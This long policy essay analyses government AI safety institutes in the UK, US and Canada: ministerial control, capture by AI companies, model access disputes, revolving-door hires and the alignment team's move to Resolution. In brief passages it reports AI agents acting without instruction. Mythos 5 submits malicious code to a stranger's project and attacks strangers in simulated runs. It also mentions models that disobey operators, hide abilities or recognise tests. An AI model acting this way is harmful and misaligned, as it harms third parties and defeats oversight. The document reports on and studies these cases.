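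ABC News went too far in reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Besides the draft guidance on uplift, the centre has released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the reported pause. In July, it also published a joint test with UK AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Both assessments cover models that anyone can download.

The public learns more about the weaknesses of foreign products than of American ones, which is a serious limitation for an institute that is supposed to inform the whole field. This pattern has an innocent explanation. An attacker can already test a downloadable model, so a public report on it gives away little, while a report on an unreleased American model might reveal a company's secrets.

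Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to study whether these models repeated Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna wrote in August that, according to press reports, the centre's latest evaluations no longer included these findings. The request weakens the claim that the government wanted only technical work with no political content. Testing a model for propaganda uses many of the same methods as testing it for racial bias, which the government had dropped. Both involve asking similar questions with small changes and comparing the answers.

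Outsiders have struggled to find out more. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued the Trump administration for documents about its voluntary AI testing framework, and the two sides reached an agreement over the documents in September. By November the administration was declining to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

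### Security, rights or loss of control

Critics of the security focus disagree about what should replace it. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, is worried about military use of AI. After the UK institute was renamed, AI Now's chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, warned that frontier models have built-in cyber weaknesses and that enemies might extract sensitive data used to train them. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to such systems being approved before they were ready, and wanted evaluators kept separate from industry.

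Her point is strong when the defence ministry is the customer. For example, a ministry might need, by spring, an AI system that sorts intelligence reports. In February, the testers might find that it occasionally reveals secret training data, a problem nobody knows how to fix. The testers work with the ministry every week and will come under pressure to approve the system with a note of caution.

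But the defence partnership that Kyle described was meant to assess whether AI could help people with science that has military uses. That is hard to do without defence scientists, because they know which details are dangerous. UK AISI also said when it began that it would not designate any system as safe, which gives some protection against the easy approvals that Khlaaf feared.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights argued for studying discrimination. They had heard evidence about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that single out workers for discipline without good reason. They thought the government had concentrated on growth, though it had taken important steps on national security.

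These harms are happening now, and measuring them is a technical problem. Suppose a prison tool assesses 1,000 low-risk prisoners from each of two groups, and wrongly marks 50 people in one group and 150 in the other as dangerous. A test that reported only the overall error rate of 10% would miss that the rate is 5% for one group and 15% for the other. An institute with good testers could measure such differences, and Canada already funds some of this work through its own safety institute.

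However, the committee mainly recommended an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee is probably right that these would help more than another research team, because scientists can show that a prison tool is unfair, but someone else needs the power to ban it.

Researchers who worry about loss of control have almost the opposite complaint. They think a security agenda addresses sufficiently severe risks but may look for their source in the wrong place. Security officials are used to asking who the attacker is. In UK AISI's cyber test of July 2026, nobody had told Mythos 5 to submit malicious code to a stranger's software project, so there was no hostile user to catch. The American focus on "demonstrable risks" makes this problem worse, because the most serious failures of control may be impossible to demonstrate until it is too late to prevent them. The UK's security agenda is much better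 on this point, because Kyle explicitly included risks from the models themselves and the institute went on to fund alignment research.

Defenders of ministers can fairly reply to all three groups that an institute spends taxpayers' money, and that voters can remove a minister but not a chief scientist. Somebody has to choose between prison software, bioweapons and rogue agents, and no scientific formula can settle that choice. Dividing the work may also be sensible, with one body studying discrimination and another catastrophic risks. This last argument has become weaker in the UK, because Kyle relied on other parts of a department that no longer exists.

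A second defence is that a security focus protects budgets. Politicians who would cut a project on "responsible AI" may hesitate to cut one on cyberattacks. This fits the British figures, since UK AISI kept its planned budget and the Treasury announced more money three months after Burnham took over. But US CAISI has also concentrated on national security, and its budget is still tiny. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, but a security label clearly isn't enough by itself. Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to Trump might bring the centre more money, but that hasn't visibly happened.

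The democratic argument is convincing when ministers choose an institute's research questions, but much weaker when they influence the answers. A minister who moves money from studying bias to studying cyberattacks is making an ordinary political choice, which voters can see and object to. If officials hide an unwelcome result, voters lose information they need to judge those officials. Critics of the new American arrangement fear that officials could also alter findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but it would be harder to notice with fewer published reports.

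### Which protections have held

All of these bodies have survived a new leader, but some kept much less of their original purpose than others. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Change of government | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Directorate in a ministry (UK AISI) | Conservative to Labour in 2024; new Labour prime minister in 2026 | New name and host, bias excluded, alignment expanded |
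| Centre in a standards agency (US CAISI) | Democratic to Republican in 2025 | Two new names, new mandate, unstable leadership, limits on publishing |
| Arm's-length agency (ARIA) | The same two British changes | Safety programme continued; its own directors changed the plan |
| Research charity (CIFAR) | New Liberal prime minister in 2025 | Grants continued; no change of party yet |

NIST's reputation as a neutral, technical body did not protect the centre inside it. UK AISI, a directorate in a British ministry, had no better legal protection but did much better, which suggests that the government's attitude matters more than where an institute sits within government. UK AISI also had some continuity in 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights noted that the new minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, who now attends Cabinet, had been a junior minister in the old department. A less sympathetic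 minister could use the powers Kyle used in 2025 to undo much of the institute's work.

ARIA has the best record of keeping its priorities when ministers change. Parliament created it by statute, so a minister can't rename it just by announcing a new name. A Conservative government founded the agency, and its Safeguarded AI programme has continued under two Labour prime ministers. This doesn't guarantee stability for researchers, because ARIA cancelled its biggest competition without ministers' involvement.

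CIFAR's independence is harder to judge. The charity chooses projects with outside experts, so a minister would find it awkward to block a particular scientist. But it already favours the government's priority areas, and a government that disliked the results could decline to renew CIFAR's funding after five years.

The House bill would rename US CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and give it some of ARIA's protection by making it harder to abolish. A statute would do less to protect directors from being fired or to get reports published unless Congress also wrote rules for those.

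## Dependence on AI companies and on one research community

New laws could protect an institute from ministers without making it more independent of the companies it tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon help pay for alignment research through a fund that UK AISI runs. AI companies also own the models UK AISI studies, and they recruit from the same small group of experts as the institute does. Critics worry that institutes will adopt the companies' view of AI risk. Some are more worried about the influence of philanthropists and researchers who feared an AI catastrophe long before governments did.

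### What capture means

Capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the interests or outlook of a group it should judge independently. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. That would include a successful letter from a patients' group. The narrower definition is more useful here because talking to companies is part of an institute's job.

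*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without corruption. Suppose a government tester wants to know how a company's safeguard works. Only the company's engineers can explain it, so she talks to them every week for a year. They are honest and helpful, and by the end she shares their view that the safeguard is about as good as anyone could build. She may be right, but nobody independent can check. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, capture is most likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI closely fits this description.

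Most institutes can't write rules, so a company can't use these institutes to keep out competitors. It could still gain a gentler test report, or public money for problems it would otherwise have paid to solve. Companies could influence institutes through money, access to models or the prospect of a job. Shared assumptions could also favor companies, if officials and company scientists trained together and worry about the same things.

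Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied industry influence on American AI policy in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like, which companies were seeking influence and how. The table shows the channels the experts mentioned most often. The study covered policymaking in general, so the last column applies its categories to institutes.

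| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it might affect an institute |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies suggest which risks to test |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby ministers for lighter testing |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies pay for the research that testers rely on |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose what to show testers |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Testers defer to famous scientists at the companies |
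| Media capture | 7 | Companies get favourable coverage of their test results |

The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that put too much weight on some goals. The interviews are good evidence of what well-informed people notice, but weak evidence of how much influence companies have. Cultural capture, for instance, may be more common than seven mentions suggest, because the people it affects are unlikely to notice it.

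Yew and Judge (2025) argued in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use evaluations and alignment techniques to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. If so, even excellent work by an institute could help companies avoid regulation. The British case doesn't fit this very well so far, because ministers became more willing to legislate in 2026, after nearly three years of voluntary testing.

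### Companies that fund research on their own products

The Alignment Project funds research on AI systems partly with money from companies that sell such systems, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. When the fund opened, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* questioned its independence for this reason.

AI companies have good reasons to fund safety research. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files costs its maker money, so OpenAI gains from better alignment methods even if it has no say in who develops them. A conflict of interest arises when research might embarrass a funder. One applicant might propose to build a cheaper monitor for AI agents, while another might propose to show that OpenAI's current monitor misses half of what it should catch. The public would benefit from both projects, but OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer the first. It might never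 have to reject the second, because a researcher who hopes for another grant may not propose it.

UK AISI reviewed the bids before OpenAI's money arrived, which gives some protection against company influence. But each funder could also score bids by its own criteria, so a company could leave a project it disliked to other backers. UK AISI could remove most of the doubt about this influence by publishing who paid for each grant and how each funder scored it.

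Amazon's computing credits may tie a laboratory to Amazon's cloud service, but the company has little stake in whether a theorem about debate is true. Support from a model developer is a greater concern if it includes use of the developer's models, because the researcher then needs the developer's goodwill to finish the project.

Money is probably the weakest form of pressure on UK AISI itself. Taxpayers cover its staff and running costs, and OpenAI's total contribution equals about 9% of one year's budget. Losing that money would hurt grant recipients much more than the institute.

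### What companies agree to share

UK AISI could not replace its access to models so easily. In February 2025 the government told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

City AM reported that UK AISI's tests had suffered from a lack of direct access to training data and weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. With the weights, a tester can retrain a model to stop refusing requests and see what it would do for someone who had stolen it. A tester who can only send questions through the company's interface usually can't do this, and has to trust that the company has supplied the version it will sell. Access has since improved in some ways. For its study of the July 2026 incident, UK AISI could read the full written reasoning of models from two rival companies.

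The American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research. The UK government signed memoranda of understanding with both companies in 2025 and published them, but they are not legally binding. UK AISI does not appear to have published its detailed testing agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may delay a report or remove parts of it. Companies need some control, since a report could reveal trade secrets or show people how to get past a safeguard. But the institute could publish the confidentiality rules without revealing the secrets.

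Even without a written veto, a company can put pressure on an institute by sending its next model late or not at all. An institute with a damaging report therefore has to weigh publishing it against what it could learn from the company's next five models. Withholding the report may seem like the responsible choice every time, and the institute would then never publish anything that embarrasses a company.

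According to Computer Weekly, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were concerned in 2024 about reports that UK AISI could not access some models before release, despite the companies' promises at the Bletchley Park summit.

Even full access gives an institute no say over a release. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch, that some of these could produce instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched the models anyway. The minister confirmed the tests and said the government had advised companies on how to protect themselves, but did not address the rest of the claim, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

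Even if the peer was right, Anthropic was not necessarily reckless, since skilled testers can get past most safeguards. The company may have fixed the worst weaknesses before release, but it alone decided whether it had done enough.

### When Washington controls access

The Lords were debating the subject because the US government had just restricted both models. One peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. The minister told the House that the models were by then unavailable worldwide, including in the US. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the US Department of Commerce had been concerned that people could bypass the models' safeguards.

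UK AISI had already finished its pre-release tests, so the June restriction did not affect them. The minister did not tell the House whether the institute's staff could keep using the models during the ban, but they had access to Mythos 5 by 28 July, the date of the cyber test that went wrong. UK AISI did lose early access in September.

| Date in 2026 | Event | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 June | The US restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Tests of both already complete |
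| 28 July | UK AISI's cyber test goes wrong | Using Mythos 5 |
| Early September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | No early test of Mythos 5.1, but a test of OpenAI's Astra |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House wants to test new models first | Early access in doubt for both companies |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has changed its mind | Companies free to share models early |

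Jones reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to bypass the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until US agencies had tested them, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. The companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The US then reversed course, which let developers work with UK AISI again without offending the administration (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

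*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which had been out for at least five weeks when the White House reversed its decision. UK AISI still received the model in time to include it in its October study.

A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models. That is a sensible precaution when a model is good at finding software flaws. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, and UK AISI can't warn them about a model it hasn't seen.

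The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had also told US CAISI to pause its public reports. By July, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models. UK AISI could therefore lose access even if it kept every company's trust. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

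### People who move between institutes and companies

Institutes need staff who know how frontier models work, and most people with that knowledge learned it at an AI company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with attracting such people despite paying less than the private sector. People who lead or oversee public AI bodies also often move to AI companies. The table lists some of the best-known cases.

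| Person | Public role | Company role |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist of UK AISI until 2026 | Previously at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, then vice-chair, of UK AISI | Previously at OpenAI |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the US institute from 2024 | Previously at OpenAI |
| Collin Burns | Head of US CAISI for four days in 2026 | Previously at Anthropic |
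| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US institute, until 2025 | Later at Anthropic |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister who founded UK AISI | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft from 2025 |
| Matt Clifford | Chair of ARIA | Announced a role at Anthropic in 2026 |

Institute staff who came from an AI company may still have friends there, or own shares whose value depends on the models they now test, and staff who hope to join a company have a reason not to annoy it. A tester thinking about two job offers might soften a sentence in a report without quite admitting to herself why, and a conflict-of-interest form would not catch this.

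The Clifford case shows how badly the ordinary rules can fit. According to the science minister's letter to Parliament, McDonald (2026), officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could keep chairing ARIA if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company. The public heard about the job on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called holding both roles "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She described the new job as a global lobbying role and pointed out that much of ARIA's research involves AI.

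Clifford resigned on 6 September. The government let him stay until 6 November for a handover, but with stricter conditions. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during the handover, and had to report to its parent department every fortnight. Onwurah said that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

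She was right to object. Recusal works when a conflict affects a few decisions a year, but the chair of an agency with two large AI safety programmes would have had to recuse himself constantly. ARIA and Anthropic already backed the same alignment fund. There is no public evidence that Clifford favoured Anthropic, but the government should have seen in August that the arrangement would not last.

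Banning these moves would do more harm than good, because an institute that refused to hire from AI companies would lose many of the people best able to catch a company's mistakes. Former employees can also be a company's harshest critics. In October 2026, people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns gave evidence to MPs, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A rule that staff must sell their shares and can't test a former employer's models for a year or two would deal with the clearest conflicts, with acceptable drawbacks.

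### One philanthropic and intellectual network

Critics on both sides of the Atlantic have also accused institutes of relying on one group of funders and researchers. Many in this group have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems. The group's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

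In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the US House Science Committee wrote to NIST asking how it would choose who received AI safety research funding through its new institute. They complained that AI safety researchers too often cited one another and did not revise their work in response to outside experts. Politico reported that one expected recipient was RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had not decided anything.

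The institute does not seem to have made the planned awards, though its small budget would explain that at least as well as the committee's letter. Whatever the quality of RAND's work, the committee had a good point about process. A public competition costs little and lets researchers outside the network show that they can do better.

The same argument came up again in 2024, when the US institute appointed Paul Christiano. VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that some NIST staff objected to his links with effective altruism.

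The network's influence is clearest in the choice of methods. In a 2018 paper, Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, proposed debate as a way to oversee AI systems. Irving later joined the British institute and Christiano the American one, Amodei runs Anthropic, and debate is a large part of UK AISI's research agenda. The people who chose debate were not neutral about it, though it may well deserve this attention.

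Philanthropic and company money also overlap. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, its investors included Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt, a founder of Schmidt Sciences, which backs the Alignment Project. These investments don't prove that either foundation favours Anthropic, but they make it harder to treat the foundations as a counterweight to the companies.

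The charge is weaker when it is about which dangers to study. In 2024 a House of Lords committee said that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to the Society for Computers and Law. People outside the network could then reasonably regard agents that disobey their operators as a concern peculiar to one group. By September 2026 the AI minister was telling Parliament about several real cases, including ones reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI itself (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The network was right to take the problem seriously, but that is not much evidence that it also knows the best way to solve it.

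### How well the defences work

The best reply to the charge of capture is that UK AISI publishes unfavourable results about its partners' models. Its October study showed Mythos 5 attacking strangers in most simulated runs, which is strong evidence that Anthropic can't simply suppress bad news. However, the incident had embarrassed UK AISI too, and Anthropic published its own assessment, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a company objected. Readers also can't tell which results an institute decided not to write up. A public register of every test, noting whether the results were published, would let them look for gaps.

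Having many funders makes it harder for one company to control the grants. If OpenAI left the Alignment Project, most of the money would remain. But having many funders does little to prevent a shared outlook, since four AI companies have similar commercial interests, and several foundations that support the same researchers may also agree on what matters. Adding another funder would reduce this problem only if it made different choices.

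Outside reviewers are most useful in answering the criticism that institutes depend on one research community. They did the early filtering for the systemic safety grants, but UK AISI's own sponsors did most of it for the Alignment Project. Outside review can't end the institutes' dependence on AI companies, because it can't compel a company to provide a model.

Defenders can also point out that institutes have no other way to study unreleased models, which is a good reason to accept voluntary terms until they have something better. But this doesn't make them less dependent on the companies. The argument also became less persuasive in September 2026, when UK AISI lost early access despite having been careful to stay on good terms with the companies.

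### The Commons report and legal powers

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry with a hearing on 13 October 2026. It questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally UK AISI and senior officials. It published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November.

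The committee praised UK AISI but found ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, and made recommendations on each. Several concern the institute's dependence on companies:

- the lack of legal powers to get access to models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- no duty to provide evidence of safety before release
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's use

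It also called for better whistleblower protection, which would give the public another source of information when a company is unwilling to share. Its broader plan combined targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

A legal right of access would directly address the fear that a company might withhold its next model from an institute that reports honestly. The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission the right to demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, and to fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than an official's disapproval.

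A British law would help less if the US government ordered a company not to share. Anthropic could not obey both governments, and would probably obey the American one. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but a company might then sell everywhere else first, and British businesses would have to wait. The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese companies, outside the UK's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. This is a good reason to pursue an international convention as well as a domestic law.

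The government would also have to decide who should use the new powers. The committee wanted government to decide how much risk is acceptable and answer to Parliament for those decisions. If a separate regulator held the power to stop a release, companies could still talk fairly openly to UK AISI's scientists. The separation would help only partly, because companies would know that the regulator could see the scientists' findings. But the people who depend most on a company's cooperation would not also have to decide whether to punish it.

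Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI rely less on early access, and instead help build a British industry of private testing firms and study problems such as how to trace what AI agents have done. They also warn it against becoming a research funder, which they think would overstretch its technical staff. Research on tracing agents would not need the US government's permission. Building a testing industry is riskier, because UK AISI would help firms win business while also helping to set the standards they had to meet, and could end up dependent on a different group of companies.

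Ministers have moved some way towards legislation. In July 2025, when an MP asked whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, a junior minister in Kyle's department answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. By 23 September 2026, the AI minister had told the committee's chair in a letter that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In October he promised to legislate where necessary. All of this came before the committee's report. Governments normally reply to select committees within two months, so a formal answer is due by the middle of January 2027.

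## Why the UK alignment team left government

A law could guarantee UK AISI access to models, but the institute also needs people who know how to study them. In June 2026 its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and other members of its alignment team started a non-profit based in California. Irving gave family reasons for leaving. The founders explained why they wanted a large organisation independent of AI companies, and they didn't complain about the government.

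### From UK AISI to Resolution

Irving left Google DeepMind for the institute in December 2023 and started work there the following April. He announced his departure in *Reflections on AISI* in May 2026, calling the job his favourite so far and saying he would continue as an adviser. He later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that it was better for his partner to be back in the US, and that London and the San Francisco Bay Area were the two places he could do his work.

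The non-profit opened in June as Sequent. It changed its name to Resolution two weeks later because, according to Irving, a friend of his had launched a software company called Sequent about a month earlier.

Three of the seven founders, Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, came from UK AISI. Pfau had co-written the safety case sketch based on debate. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. The other four founders came from Timaeus, a group that does alignment research using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. More alignment researchers from UK AISI joined them, but Resolution did not say how many.

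Pirate Wires (2026) reported that in the week of 10 July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Of this, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The table compares the grant with the Alignment Project, using an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| | Alignment Project | Resolution's grant |
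|---|---|---|
| Total | £27m | About £120m, of which £81m is firm |
| Funders | 16 | 1 |
| Recipients | 60 projects in 8 countries | One organisation, with a small budget for grants to others |
| Time to decide | About five months from the first deadline | Six weeks from the first conversation |

The grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's total and twice UK AISI's planned budget for a year. But Resolution will spend most of it on its own staff and computers, while the Alignment Project tried to bring mathematicians, economists and others into the field. University researchers who were waiting for the Alignment Project's missing second funding round can't count on Resolution to replace it.

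Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. UK AISI has just over 100 technical staff across all subjects, so Resolution could grow to most of that size while working only on alignment. The founders didn't say how many people were on their old team, but it was almost certainly much smaller than 40, since UK AISI was still advertising it as a new team in June 2025.

### The founders' case for a large organisation

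The founders don't think any single approach to alignment is likely to work, so they want to try many at once. If Resolution backed six approaches, each with an independent 15% chance of success, there would be a 62% chance that at least one succeeded. The chance would be lower if all six shared a mistake, such as relying on mathematical models that leave out something important about real AI systems.

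The planned approaches include debate, learning theory, game theory and research on "personas", the clusters of related traits that a model learns from human writing. In one experiment that Irving described to 80,000 Hours, researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws, and it also began to express admiration for dictators. If researchers understood why such traits go together, they might be able to make good behaviour spread in the same way.

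The founders argue for putting all this work in one organisation because one group's result can fill a gap in another's. A game theorist might prove that two AI debaters both do best by being honest once they settle into a stable pattern. The proof is useless if ordinary training never leads them to that pattern, and a learning theorist is better placed to find out whether it does. Resolution worries that separate organisations might share ideas only every six months. Irving thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will most likely arrive within two to three years, which would leave time for only four to six exchanges.

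Resolution also plans to spend heavily on automated research. Theory suits this well because software can check whether a proof is correct. If an AI system suggests 1,000 theorems with proofs, a researcher can use a proof checker to discard the bad proofs and read only the rest. AI's recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, encouraged the founders.

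However, the hardest part of theory is often deciding what to prove, and a proof checker cannot detect that a researcher has chosen the wrong definition. The founders accept that automation might not work in time, and cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by Bowkis and colleagues that Irving counts as partly his own work. Irving thinks mistakes about capabilities are easier to correct than mistakes about alignment, because a company that makes one gets a weak model, notices and tries again. After a mistake about alignment, the model may seem fine until it does something disastrous. Automation could therefore speed up work on capabilities more reliably than work on safety.

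Security is another reason to be large. AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with a group that can't protect them, and a large organisation can spread the cost of protection across its teams. The founders also warned that companies might not be the only ones deciding who gets access, and the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models soon proved them right. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September for US organisations only, Resolution probably benefited from having a base in Berkeley, although it also has researchers in London and Melbourne.

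Finally, the founders want to be free to announce bad news. They wrote that they "might need to yell" if they found only obstacles, and that this would be easier from outside an AI company. Irving has since said that he would rather publish obstacles and successes all the time than wait until the end to raise the alarm. He wants alignment researchers to value negative results as highly as complexity theorists do, since some of the best-known results in that field show why whole families of methods can't settle a famous question. Clark, in *Import AI 461*, welcomed the group's freedom to raise the alarm about AI companies, even though he co-founded one of them, Anthropic.

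These are all reasons not to join an AI company, where Resolution's founders think safety research has narrowed to too few ideas, most of them experimental. They didn't compare Resolution with staying at UK AISI. Irving thought friction with the rest of government had mostly decreased during his time there, and that the institute was less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined.

Resolution's funding could also threaten its independence. It begins with a single funder, and in its grant announcement Resolution looked forward to large donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who make money when Anthropic sells shares to the public. If those donations arrive, an organisation set up partly to criticise AI companies will depend on donors whose wealth depends on those companies' success.

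### Irving's earlier case for joining government

In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Irving gave two reasons for moving from a company to the government. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that too few senior technical people were helping governments and companies to coordinate. He also thought that most people at AI companies meant well but that competition kept pushing them to hurry. He asked many people about the decision, and all but one thought he would do more good at the institute.

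He still believed this when he left. He told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or non-profits, because one more researcher adds less where there are already many. He also said that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. UK AISI could present the findings of independent testers such as METR and Apollo to foreign officials alongside its own, and the officials would take them more seriously than if the testers had come alone, but a non-profit in Berkeley can't easily give testers that help.

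His opinion of independent research changed. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, and he expected to give it up to advise on policy. In *Reflections on AISI* he called this "a bad take". He had come to think that some of the institute's work was good because it happened in government, and some simply because the institute was independent and had many talented people.

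Alignment theory can mostly be done outside government, since proving a theorem about debate doesn't require a security clearance or a meeting with a minister. Moving this research to a non-profit is therefore consistent with his argument for working in government. The loss of his advice to officials is more serious. By the end, he was spending about 80% of his time on broad work across most of the institute's research teams, and he can't do as much of that as a part-time adviser in California.

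### The alignment work that remains

UK AISI still studies alignment, mainly by looking for misaligned behaviour in existing models. Its Red Team has an alignment group that tests for deception and other loss-of-control risks, according to the institute's July 2026 recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*. Robert Kirk is the group's acting lead, according to MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*. His colleague Alexandra Souly helped study Mythos 5's attacks.

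A separate Model Transparency team, led by Joseph Bloom, studies models that recognise tests, hide their abilities or give misleading accounts of their reasoning. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement from June, describes plans for a benchmark to measure how easily people can monitor a model's written reasoning. Early in 2026, UK AISI was hiring for a team under Benjamin Hilton to model how AI agents could cause harm and find practical ways to prevent it.

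The October study of Mythos 5 is good evidence that the institute can still do serious alignment research. It is less clear who will continue its work on debate and complexity theory. In August the Alignment Project still promised grantees help from UK AISI's alignment team on its website, but the page may have been out of date. Grantees who rely on the team's advice would quickly notice if they were getting less of it.

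The institute's senior leadership has also changed. In March 2025 UK AISI listed five leaders:

| Leader | Post in March 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Director | Left the post in 2025; a director general for AI in government by June 2026 |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Became vice-chair in autumn 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director | Became chief scientist, then left in 2026 |
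| Yarin Gal | Research director | A former research director by November 2026 |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Still in post around June 2026 |

Four of the five left their posts within about 20 months. That is high turnover for a young organisation, but it isn't evidence that people were leaving government in general. Ilott took a more senior government job, and the Cabinet Office attributed Leung's change of role to personal circumstances.

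Adam Beaumont replaced Ilott on an interim basis. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* suggested that choosing a former intelligence official would strengthen the institute's focus on national security. In June 2026 UK AISI advertised for a permanent director and a chief research officer to run the institute together. Two months later it appointed Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Neither took the chief research officer's job. De Zoete is a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped to set up the institute. Burnikell had previously led its research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, so his appointment gives the staff some continuity.

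In August UK AISI was also looking for someone to lead a research team. By November its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed no open technical jobs. The institute may have filled its vacancies or paused hiring.

### Pay and recruitment

The institute pays technical staff far more than ordinary civil servants of similar rank, but its pay still has a ceiling. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. An offer of £145,000 consists of a £71,525 basic salary and a £73,475 technical allowance. The employer's pension contribution is a generous 28.97%, but only of the basic salary, so it comes to about £20,700 at that level.

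In June, UK AISI was seeking Model Transparency researchers, who would usually earn £85,000 to £95,000, or up to £115,000 for exceptional candidates. Resolution offers pay well above the norms for non-profits and universities, though it can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. UK AISI now has to compete with well-funded non-profits as well as companies, which could make recruitment harder. However, none of Resolution's founders has publicly given pay as a reason for leaving.

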